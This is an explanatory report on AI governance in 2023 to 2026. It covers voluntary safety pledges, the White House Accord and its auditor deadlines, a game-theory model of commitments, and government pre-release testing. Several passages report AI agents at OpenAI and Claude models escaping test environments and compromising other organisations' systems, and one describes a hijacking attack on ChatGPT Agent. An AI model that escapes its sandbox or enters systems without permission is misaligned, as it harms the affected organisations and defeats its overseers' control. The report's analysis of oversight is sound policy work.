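# How governments, AI companies and investors develop AI governance practices, and how these compare with law

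## Who takes part in AI governance and what they can do

AI governance is the rules, institutions and habits that steer how organisations build and release artificial intelligence. Much of the current argument concerns frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, and the few companies that train them, known as frontier developers. The American developers discussed most are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX). The United States has no federal statute written for their models. President Trump opposes one and Congress is at an impasse, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026). Some US states and the European Union do have such laws. Companies have also adopted practices, often before these laws, either on their own or with governments, investors and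 outside experts.

### The parties

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that different people hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and that no structure connects them.

Frontier developers build the models and make the decisions about them. They also control the pre-release access and the records of what went wrong that everyone else needs to judge them. Even the company itself can be slow to understand what went wrong. Between May and July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers had noticed some of the traffic in May, but nobody understood what it meant until an audit in July. Outsiders learn of such incidents when the company chooses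 to disclose them, unless a law requires it to.

Startups mostly build products on top of frontier models or train smaller models of their own. They have little leverage beyond their business as customers, and they are often left out of negotiations. In August 2026 the big developers agreed with the White House on a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. The rules stayed private, and smaller labs were unhappy about it, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. A deal among only the largest labs also leaves the others unbound.

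Money comes from venture investors, who buy stakes in young companies and can set conditions before they pay, and from the shareholders of larger ones. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), investors can raise concerns with management, vote on resolutions, replace the board, sell their shares or sue. They may not want to use those powers to encourage caution. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that investors could take risk into account when they value companies, but more often reward speed. They cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic alone entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Anthropic has to meet those commitments from future sales or new capital, which gives it a reason to move quickly.

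Government bodies have very different powers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models before their release, but only by agreement. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, lists Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI as parties to such agreements. Other parts of government can impose binding restrictions. On 12 June 2026 the federal government used an export control directive to cut off non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Legislatures can penalize conduct and make it a condition of market access, so a company that sells in the European Union must control for more kinds of risk than one that operates only in the United States. However, a legislature's authority ends at the border, and AI companies can move to another jurisdiction.

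Outside evaluators and auditors examine a model or the company behind it, and they can issue warnings and publish their findings. As of October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues could find no frontier laboratory that had described who outside the company can stop anything.

Internal governance means the rules, teams and decision rights by which a company controls its own AI work. External governance means checks on the company by outside parties (governments, auditors, industry bodies and investors). The distinction is not always clear. *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (Cihon, Schuett and Baum, 2021) counts investors as insiders, along with managers and workers. A venture investor with a board seat probably is an insider, but a pension fund that only reads the annual report is not. Outside pressure can also affect internal decisions. In 2018, Google's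 managers pulled the company out of Project Maven, a Pentagon project to classify drone video, after press coverage and staff protests.

### From company habit to statute

Governance practices differ in how binding they are. To tell them apart, it is enough to ask who writes the rule, whom it covers, who checks compliance, and what happens when someone breaks it.

| Arrangement | Who writes it | Whom it covers | Who checks | What follows a breach |
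|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company habit or policy | The company | That company | Its own staff and board | Internal discipline, bad press; or the company rewrites the policy |
| Joint pledge | Companies, often with a government | The signers | Often nobody with a duty to do so | Bad press, and a stronger case for legislation |
| Technical standard | A standards body's committee | Organisations that adopt it | A certifier, if the adopter hires one | Loss of the certificate |
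| Co-regulation | Industry and experts, filling in a duty set by law | Companies under that duty | A regulator, or a private body that government authorises | Loss of approved status, then legal penalties |
| Statute | A legislature | Every company that fits its definitions | Regulators, prosecutors, courts | A fine or another legal consequence |

A company can abandon its own policies. After Project Maven, Google said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It formally dropped that promise in early 2025, citing competition and a complicated geopolitical landscape. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford accepts that the change may have had merit but objects that a company can do this whenever it likes, with little immediate consequence.

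Companies can also make pledges jointly, which gives each promise witnesses. Six companies signed the White House Accord in September 2026. It had no announced means of enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signers have since agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, but there is no date by which the auditors must finish, as Stan noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

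Such pledges are a form of industry self-regulation, in which the participants set the standards and enforcement depends on reputation, contracts and pressure between companies. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI models while they are running, compared four scenarios and rated self-regulation the weakest. Three measures were impossible under it because each needs a trusted third party to certify that a company's statements are true. The rating would change if the industry set up an independent checker. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) similarly distinguishes between companies exchanging information with government and companies answering to an independent body with its own standards. BBB National Programs runs such bodies, so it has an interest in the argument. There is reasonable historical support for industry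 bodies that check their members. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how New York's banks policed one another through their clearing house before the US had a central bank. The clearing house investigated members that were the subject of rumours and published its findings. It suspended or expelled any bank that did not pass, and expulsion hurt a bank because membership was valuable.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 AI standards. One of the better-known AI standards is ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work. Technical standards are not enforceable by themselves, but a legislature can make one enforceable by naming it in a law, which lawyers call incorporation by reference.

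In co-regulation, the law sets a duty and others work out the details. The EU AI Act places broad duties on developers of the most capable models, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out measures for meeting them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further, proposing that competing private bodies write the standards and run the audits, while government licenses those bodies and reviews the licences periodically. Competition is meant to produce better ways of governing, but it could also lead private regulators to compete on leniency, which would make the licence reviews an important safeguard.

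Voluntary practices can have legal consequences. When a court decides whether a company was negligent, it often considers what similar companies do, so a practice that began as a voluntary promise can become the standard applied in a lawsuit. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, already acts against companies that make deceptive claims about their AI. Voluntary practices can also become law over time. Wildeford describes a common path from one company's policy to a joint pledge, then to accepted best practice, and then to statute. His example is aviation, which had decades to follow this path, and he doubts that there will be as much time with AI.

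### Why a company might hold back unasked, and why it might not

Safety work takes money and time. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, gives reasons a company might still do it. Customers prefer safe products and will pay more for them. An accident damages a company's reputation, invites lawsuits and may lead to burdensome regulation for the whole industry. Employees and managers also care how their work affects people, which the usual models of profit-seeking firms leave out. Liability, at least, is now a concern for developers. In the prospectus for its public listing, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

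Each of these incentives is weaker in AI than in, say, cars. A buyer cannot inspect a large neural network for safety, and often the developer cannot either. Many of the people an accident would hurt are not customers, so their losses do not reduce the company's sales. The damages from a big enough disaster would exceed what the company could pay, which limits how much the threat of a lawsuit can deter it.

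If coming first in AI is worth much more than coming second, a company that moves money from testing to speed improves its position and worsens its rivals', so they respond in kind. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, because all the companies would be better off holding to a high standard together, but each has a reason to slip. They argue that drug companies, which also want to be first, have not raced to the bottom in this way because regulation, liability and market pressure have raised the minimum standard. They acknowledge that their argument assumes AI rewards first movers at least moderately, although in many industries latecomers do better.

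### A promise between two companies

Suppose developers A and B promise each other to test every model thoroughly before release. Each can keep the promise or test less thoroughly. The payoffs are made-up profits.

| | B keeps the promise | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the promise** | A 8, B 8 | A 3, B 10 |
| **A cuts corners** | A 10, B 3 | A 5, B 5 |

If B keeps the promise, A gets 8 by keeping it and 10 by cheating. If B cheats, A gets 3 by keeping it and 5 by cheating. A gets 2 more by cheating whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both cheat and get 5 each when they could have had 8. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise alone doesn't remove the incentive to cheat.

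Small changes in the payoffs give quite different results:

| Situation | A's payoff if B keeps: keep / cut | A's payoff if B cuts: keep / cut | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare promise | 8 / 10 | 3 / 5 | Both cut corners |
| Customers punish a lone cheater by 3 | 8 / 7 | 3 / 5 | The promise holds if each trusts the other |
| Certain penalty of 3 for cheating | 8 / 7 | 3 / 2 | Both keep the promise |
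| Penalty of 3, with half of cheats caught | 8 / 8.5 | 3 / 3.5 | Both cut corners |

In the second row, both companies keep the promise without any enforcement, but only while each expects the other to keep it. Customers can punish a careless developer by switching to a careful one, but they can't do this if both are careless.

The two companies can also have reason to keep a promise if they face the same choice with every new model. Suppose a company that is cheated once cuts corners from then on. The cheater then gains 2 now and loses 3 in each later round, so it comes out ahead on average only if the chance of another round is below 40%. This deters cheating only if the companies can detect it and expect more rounds. Askell and colleagues note that very rapid progress would make the race more like a game played once, which would remove this reason for restraint.

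For a penalty to work, its size multiplied by the chance of getting caught must exceed the 2 gained by cheating. A penalty of 3 needs a chance of detection above two in three, and if the chance is only one in two, the penalty must exceed 4. Repeated inspection raises the chance of detection. In the race model of *To regulate or not* (2019), a company that skips precautions may be found out at every step. A one-in-five chance at each of six steps gives a total chance of about 74%, which is enough for a penalty of 3 to work. The quality of inspection also matters. *Both eyes open* (2023) includes a type of company that develops safely only when it sees that the regulator has invested in good vetting.

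A company may accept the risk of punishment if refusing would leave it worse off. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models companies that can refuse to commit without being sanctioned, under a deal that takes effect only when all parties agree. With the figures above and a guaranteed penalty of 3, each company gets 8 if both sign. If either refuses, there is no deal, both cut corners, and each gets 5. If the deal instead bound signers regardless of who stayed out, a holdout would get 10, and the incentive to sign would disappear.

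Unlike the stakes in the table, the real gain from cutting corners at the frontier is unknown, but a fine of a few million dollars would be tiny beside computing commitments in the hundreds of billions. The table also leaves out everyone except the two companies. When rivals break an agreement to keep prices high, the public benefits, and antitrust law is partly meant to make such agreements fail. An agreement on safety deserves different treatment only because breaking it harms other people.

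### Dates, July 2023 to December 2026

CSIS gives the dates of the laws and of most other events up to June 2026.

- **21 July 2023:** first White House pledges, as reported in Crowell & Moring's *Private Sector Helps Lead the Way* (2023)
- **12 September 2023:** second round of pledges, the subject of the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023)
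- **Autumn 2023:** Executive Order 14110; UK AI Safety Summit
- **May 2024:** Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments
- **June 2024:** EU AI Act
- **September 2024:** veto of California's S.B. 1047
- **February 2025:** Paris AI Action Summit
- **September 2025:** California's S.B. 53
- **December 2025:** New York's RAISE Act
- **April 2026:** restricted release of Anthropic's Mythos
- **June 2026:** executive order on voluntary pre-release access; export control directive
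- **August 2026:** private review framework between the White House and large developers
- **29 September 2026:** White House Accord, the lead item in Hiscott and Hendrycks's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026)
- **3 December 2026:** meeting on the Accord's deadlines, covered in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*
- **31 December 2026:** deadline for the signers to hire external auditors

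## Safety pledges that governments and AI companies write together

A joint pledge usually starts when a government invites the heads of a few AI companies to a meeting. The two sides agree on a short text, which creates no legal duties, and announce it together. The government brings publicity and some pressure, since it could try to legislate if the companies refused. The companies know best what their models can do and what safeguards would cost, so they have a lot of influence over the wording. Four of these pledges have involved the leading American developers: the White House commitments of 2023, the Seoul commitments of 2024, the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, and the White House Accord of September 2026.

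### The 2023 White House commitments

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two months later those four companies, together with Amazon, Meta and the startup Inflection, made the first set of pledges. The administration also consulted twenty other governments, from Japan and the United Kingdom to Kenya and Chile. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* presented the result under the headings of safety, security and trust. There were eight commitments:

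1. Test AI systems for security before release, inside and outside the company, with independent experts doing part of the work.
2. Share information about managing risks with other companies, governments, civil society and academics.
3. Invest in protecting unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) from hackers and insiders.
4. Help outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities.
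5. Develop technical means, such as watermarks, of telling users that AI generated something.
6. Report publicly on what each system can do, where it fails, and which uses are appropriate.
7. Give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with large problems such as cancer and climate change.

The first and sixth promises are the easiest to check, because they depend on whether a company brought in outside testers and whether it published a report on a new model. However, a company could keep the first promise with either two weeks of testing or six months. The full July text listed subjects for the tests, including help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and a model's ability to copy itself, but it didn't define what result would count as failing. It is hard to see how any AI company could break the eighth promise.

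Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple was the only company to join in the third round, in July 2024, and became the sixteenth signatory.

The July and September texts had the same eight commitments but covered different models. In July, commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to generative models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. In September, they applied to generative models more powerful overall than the signing company's own most advanced model. Most of the new signatories were well behind the frontier, so the July wording would have committed them to almost nothing. Under the September wording, a new IBM model that beat all the company's earlier ones would be covered even if it was weaker than GPT-4.

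Both versions left out models already on the market. Both also compared new models with the "current" best, without making clear what "current" meant. If it meant the best model on the day of signing, almost every serious release would be covered within a year or two. If it meant the best model at the time of each new release, a company's cheaper and smaller models might never be covered, although far more people might use them.

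The Biden administration called the commitments a bridge to government action, and the companies said they intended to keep them until regulation covering much the same subjects came into force. In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress has passed no statute to replace the pledges, so they should still apply on the companies' own terms. No official is responsible for checking whether the companies still follow them.

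Nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept their 2023 commitments either. PBS reported at the time that some of the commitments involved third-party oversight, but without details of who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Outsiders had to check the companies' progress themselves. In December 2024 the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, was preparing a report on the signatories' progress. Its researchers gathered what they could from public material, then wrote to Amazon's press address asking for a statement on its progress within about a month. A company could ignore such a request with little consequence. Researchers who later scored the sixteen companies on public evidence found that results varied widely.

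### Seoul and the promise to publish

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a pledge with a deadline, at the AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted in May 2024. Four more joined later. The signatories came from more places than in 2023 and included Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China, along with the large American developers.

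Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework, meaning a document on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do on finding them. The deadline was the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to explain several things:

- how the company assesses severe risks over a model's life, including before release and, where appropriate, before training
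- the thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it
- how the company would keep risks below those thresholds
- what it would do if a model reached one.

The company promised not to develop or deploy the model if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold. None of the 2023 commitments included this promise.

Signatories also agreed to assign responsibility for these commitments inside the company, to be open about how they were carrying them out, and to explain how outsiders were involved in the process. They could withhold details from the public that would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the public benefit, but they were still supposed to share more with trusted parties, such as their home governments.

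The Seoul commitments were much easier to check than most of the 2023 ones, because anyone could look on a company's website in February 2025 and see whether it had published a framework. Several signatories missed that deadline. Judging the frameworks was harder, because the commitments required thresholds but let each company set its own, with input from others where appropriate. A developer could set a threshold so high that no model would reach it for years and still meet the commitments. It could also revise its framework later, since its promises to write and follow one were not legally binding.

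### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

The G7 countries began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, under Japan's presidency, and that October they published a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Several of its eleven actions resemble the White House commitments: testing for risks, securing systems, reporting publicly on capabilities and limits, and helping users to recognise AI-generated content. Others are broader, such as supporting international technical standards and protecting personal data and intellectual property.

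The G7 wrote the code for any organisation that chose to follow it, so at first nobody could tell which ones did. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries that does much of the G7's technical work on AI, launched a reporting framework to try to solve this. Participating companies fill in a seven-part questionnaire on subjects including risk identification, information security, incident management and research. They explain how they define and classify the risks that developers are meant to identify and reduce under the code, how they test for them, and whether they use outside experts. The OECD then publishes their answers.

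About twenty organisations sent in the first reports, which appeared in April 2025. The participants included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese firms that had signed neither of the other pledges. The OECD asks participants to update their answers every year.

The main benefit of the common format is that readers can compare companies' answers to the same question, which is difficult with safety frameworks that each have their own structure and vocabulary. Regular updates also mean that a company that changes its practices has to describe the change or leave an outdated answer on a public website. But the OECD doesn't check whether the answers are true, and a developer with something to hide can decline to take part.

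### The White House Accord

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, reportedly drafted the newest pledge, which covers his own company. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports by Semafor and Politico that the idea came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and sent round a draft before a White House lunch the following week. Huang helped to win support among the guests, and two of Politico's five sources said that he and administration officials had also helped to shape the text. Meta declined to comment. Both outlets relied on unnamed sources, though each had several.

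Trump and six company leaders signed the accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Zuckerberg and Huang. White House statements list Musk's company as SpaceX, which owns xAI. The document is titled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

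Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon were at the lunch, but neither company signed the accord. Both companies had signed the 2023 and Seoul pledges. The accord therefore covers fewer large American developers than the pledge Biden obtained three years earlier, and no foreign ones.

The companies had a reason to want a written pledge that week, five weeks before the midterm elections. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cited a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought it would be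 good to slow AI development.

The main text fits on one page and asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino describes:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and after deployment. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, and making sure that models do not hack into systems or reach them in unintended ways.
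2. **An internal checking team.** A team inside the company checks that the controls and monitoring work, and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outside party assesses whether the controls work.
4. **An independent board committee.** Members of the board receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

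In an incident like Anthropic's, a model under test finds a way onto the internet. The first layer should detect the traffic and cut it off. If it doesn't, the second layer should notice that the monitoring failed and get it repaired. The auditor should check whether the repair worked and whether similar gaps exist elsewhere. The board committee should hear about all of this from three separate groups, which makes it harder for managers to play the problem down. Large banks organise their financial controls in a similar way.

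All four layers deal with whether a company's controls work. None of them, at least in Mascellino's account, sets a level of danger at which a company must hold a model back. All six companies had already promised to hold models back at such a level when they signed the Seoul commitments. The accord adds checkers but does not repeat that promise. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

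### The deadlines of December 2026

The accord set no dates. Over the next two months, the administration set up a body to follow up on it. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported on 4 October that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would lead a "Super Intelligence Force". The force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. It also told AI companies to report incidents. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quoted the warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

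On 3 December the force met representatives of the six companies, and the White House published a set of dates that evening. Stan lists five commitments for each company:

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for its technical controls |
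| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and review compliance |

The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that the roadmaps due in December should cover cybersecurity and biosecurity. At the meeting, the task force and the companies also repeated the government's view that AI companies' recent cryptography discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat.

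These dates are an improvement on September. By New Year's Day, people will be able to ask each company who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be informative. The Jerusalem Post and The News International covered the meeting but named no auditor that any of the six companies had already hired.

However, a company can meet its December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. The pledge sets no date for the auditor to start or finish, so the first audit could arrive in February 2027 or a year later, after several more models have come out. The board committee could easily meet in January with no outside findings to discuss, although receiving them is one of its main purposes. The companies say only that they "will aim to" hold that meeting.

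The order of the deadlines is also a little odd. Each company hires its auditor a month before it has to have minimum standards for its controls, so there may be no agreed standard to audit against yet. Each company sets those standards for itself. The auditor's job changed between the two texts. In the September text, the auditor was to assess whether controls work. Under the December statement, companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which could mean continuous monitoring or could just be loose wording.

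Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A narrow assessment by a firm that helped design the controls under review would fulfil the pledge, as would a thorough assessment by an independent firm. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties before work begins, and reports that make clear what the assessor left out. Desai's company sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from rules that favour accredited firms, but the accord does lack these definitions, and the December dates did not supply them.

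### The four pledges side by side

| Pledge | Precision | Deadline | Verification | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Eight subjects, with few measurable minimums; only newer and stronger models where a commitment concerns particular models | None | No appointed checker; outsiders compare promises with public documents | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | A list of what a safety framework must contain; each company sets its own thresholds | Paris summit, February 2025 | Anyone can see whether a framework exists; no appointed checker | None |
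| Hiroshima code and OECD reporting, 2023 and 2025 | Eleven broad actions, then a fixed set of questions | None for the actions; first reports in April 2025, then yearly updates | The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them | None |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Four layers of control; each company decides what the controls are | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, but none for finishing an audit | An auditor that the company chooses and pays, and a committee of its own board | None announced |

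Of the four pledges, only the accord requires every signatory to pay an outsider to examine its controls. The Seoul pledge is still the most demanding about what a company must do about a dangerous model. The best single pledge would probably combine Seoul's thresholds, the OECD's common questions and the accord's auditor. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have already agreed to each of those parts separately.

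### Whether the accord is a useful start

Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start", and something the whole industry could agree on. Londono (2026) takes a similar view in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Londono considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Trump argued for self-policing because the models are very complex and therefore hard for outsiders to get into. That argument is hard to reconcile with the accord's third layer, which depends on an outsider getting into the models.

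Events since September give the supporters some evidence. It took about nine weeks to get from a page without dates to five dated commitments, while the 2023 commitments were never given dates. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgment that the December meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement.

Critics doubt that such a promise can restrain anyone. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the harm to Americans. Duball quotes Pascal as objecting to incentives that let developers make unsafe decisions when the public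 bears the consequences.

In the earlier example of two companies, a penalty kept them to their promise only if it was large enough and likely enough. A competent outside auditor makes a company that breaks its promise more likely to be caught. But the accord doesn't increase the penalty, and if the penalty is zero, a higher chance of being caught won't deter anyone.

The supporters' best reply is that penalties can come from elsewhere. With 73% of the public already worried, a company could lose customers if a bad audit became public. The audit could also be used in court. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach, under a California law on computer access. If a company falsely said it had met a deadline, the FTC might also pursue it for deceiving consumers. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force.

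All of this depends on the findings becoming public, but the published deadlines include no date for releasing an audit. Most of the accord's terms are also too vague for anyone to prove a breach. A breach of the December commitments would be easier to prove, since a claim to have hired an auditor is either true or false. Even then, the government might not act. When Trump listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC. The administration also has close ties to the companies it would have to punish. Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump.

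Supporters can also argue that an imperfect audit is better than none, since no federal statute is in prospect and Pascal's remedy is therefore unavailable in Washington for now. This argument is strong unless the accord makes legislation less likely, which it might. Speaking after the lunch, Johnson said that technological change had made the House's earlier proposals for AI legislation obsolete and that consensus was elusive. A pledge signed by the president gives legislators another reason to wait. However, a law requiring audits could also be easier to pass later if the largest companies were already paying for them.

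A more practical worry is what happens when safety staff and managers disagree. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face breach. According to company emails, executives had pressed for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. Under the accord, staff like these would have a checking team to support them and a board committee to report to, which could well have helped. But none of the four layers clearly gives anyone the power to delay a release, and the companies have set no date for deciding who should have it.

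## Government testing of AI models before release

Under the White House Accord, each company chooses and pays its own auditor. Government testers, by contrast, don't depend on developers for fees, and they can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. In the United States, CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, does most of this work. The UK government set up a counterpart, the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. Both can test a model before release only if the developer agrees.

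Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first American testing agreements in August 2024 with CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute. MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026, CAISI also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

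### What happens under a testing agreement

The developer first gives the evaluators access to the model. It often supplies a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. An ordinary chatbot will refuse to help design a pathogen, and testers cannot learn from the refusal whether the model is capable of helping. Anyone who bypassed the safeguards after release would have something close to the version CAISI tested. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where officials can use questions they would never send to a company's servers.

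NIST's announcement gives no minimum period for the tests, so evaluators have only two weeks if a company brings in a model two weeks before launch. The UK institute also has to negotiate how long it has for testing. A short test tends to understate what a model can do, because testers need time to build the tools and prompts that bring out its full abilities.

CAISI concentrates on national security risks, such as hacking and biological weapons. The UK institute covers these too, and also studies how robust safeguards are and whether models could escape human control. Neither focuses on bias or privacy, which were part of the 2023 White House commitments.

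The developer receives feedback and can fix problems before launch. Evaluators from other parts of the US government may take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, also provides feedback. The public sees only what the institutes publish. In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while they carried out a new executive order, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

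NIST describes no power for CAISI to delay a release. CAISI can warn the developer and tell other officials what it found, but the developer decides whether to release the model. The same is true in Britain.

### What the tests have found

The two institutes published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024. They had tested it before release on hacking, biology and software development, and ran the same tests on several released models for comparison. For the hacking tests, the American team used 40 public challenges in which a model has to break into a program or defeat a cipher to recover a hidden piece of text. o1 solved 18 of them (45%), while the best of the other models solved 35%. Three of the challenges o1 solved were cryptography problems that no other model had solved. On tasks that involved improving another AI model, o1 scored 48%, against 49% for the best comparison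 model.

The measurements were useful, but the report set no pass mark, so no score could have counted against a release. The report also came out about two weeks after o1, so customers deciding on launch day whether to use the model had to rely on OpenAI's own account.

In a later case, in 2025, testing by CAISI led OpenAI to fix security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a web browser and other software for its user. CAISI had early access to the product and continued testing after the launch. It found two flaws that, combined with a trick for hijacking the agent, let an attacker take over the computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of learning of them. A company has good reason to cooperate with testing when, as here, the fix is quick and the product can stay on sale. It is much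 less clear what would happen if testers found a danger that only a long delay could remove.

### Mythos and the June executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model but said it would not release it to the public because the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to selected organisations that could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

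A company has commercial reasons to advertise how powerful its model is, so independent evidence was valuable. The UK institute published its own results that month. One of its tests simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control, which the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. No one was defending the simulated network, so a well-protected company might be much harder to attack.

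binarybreakaway (2026), in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, a personal newsletter, traces the June executive order to Anthropic's announcement. The timing and the subject both fit, as the order is mostly about hacking. Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May but cancelled the event. PBS News quotes him as saying that he didn't want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China. He signed a revised text on 2 June.

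The order sets up a review that developers may join. It works in stages:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, leads a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that this process also determines the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
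2. A participating developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
3. Trusted partners then get early access, partly so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.
4. The developer releases the model more widely.

BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, reports that the May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had wanted 14. It interprets the 30 days as coming before the trusted partners get the model, so the public could wait longer than a month. But NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026) describes a review 30 days before full public release. The difference could matter a lot to a developer whose rivals release new models every few weeks.

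The threshold depends on hacking ability, so a model that was exceptional at biology but mediocre at hacking might never count as covered. CAISI could still test it under its own agreement with the developer.

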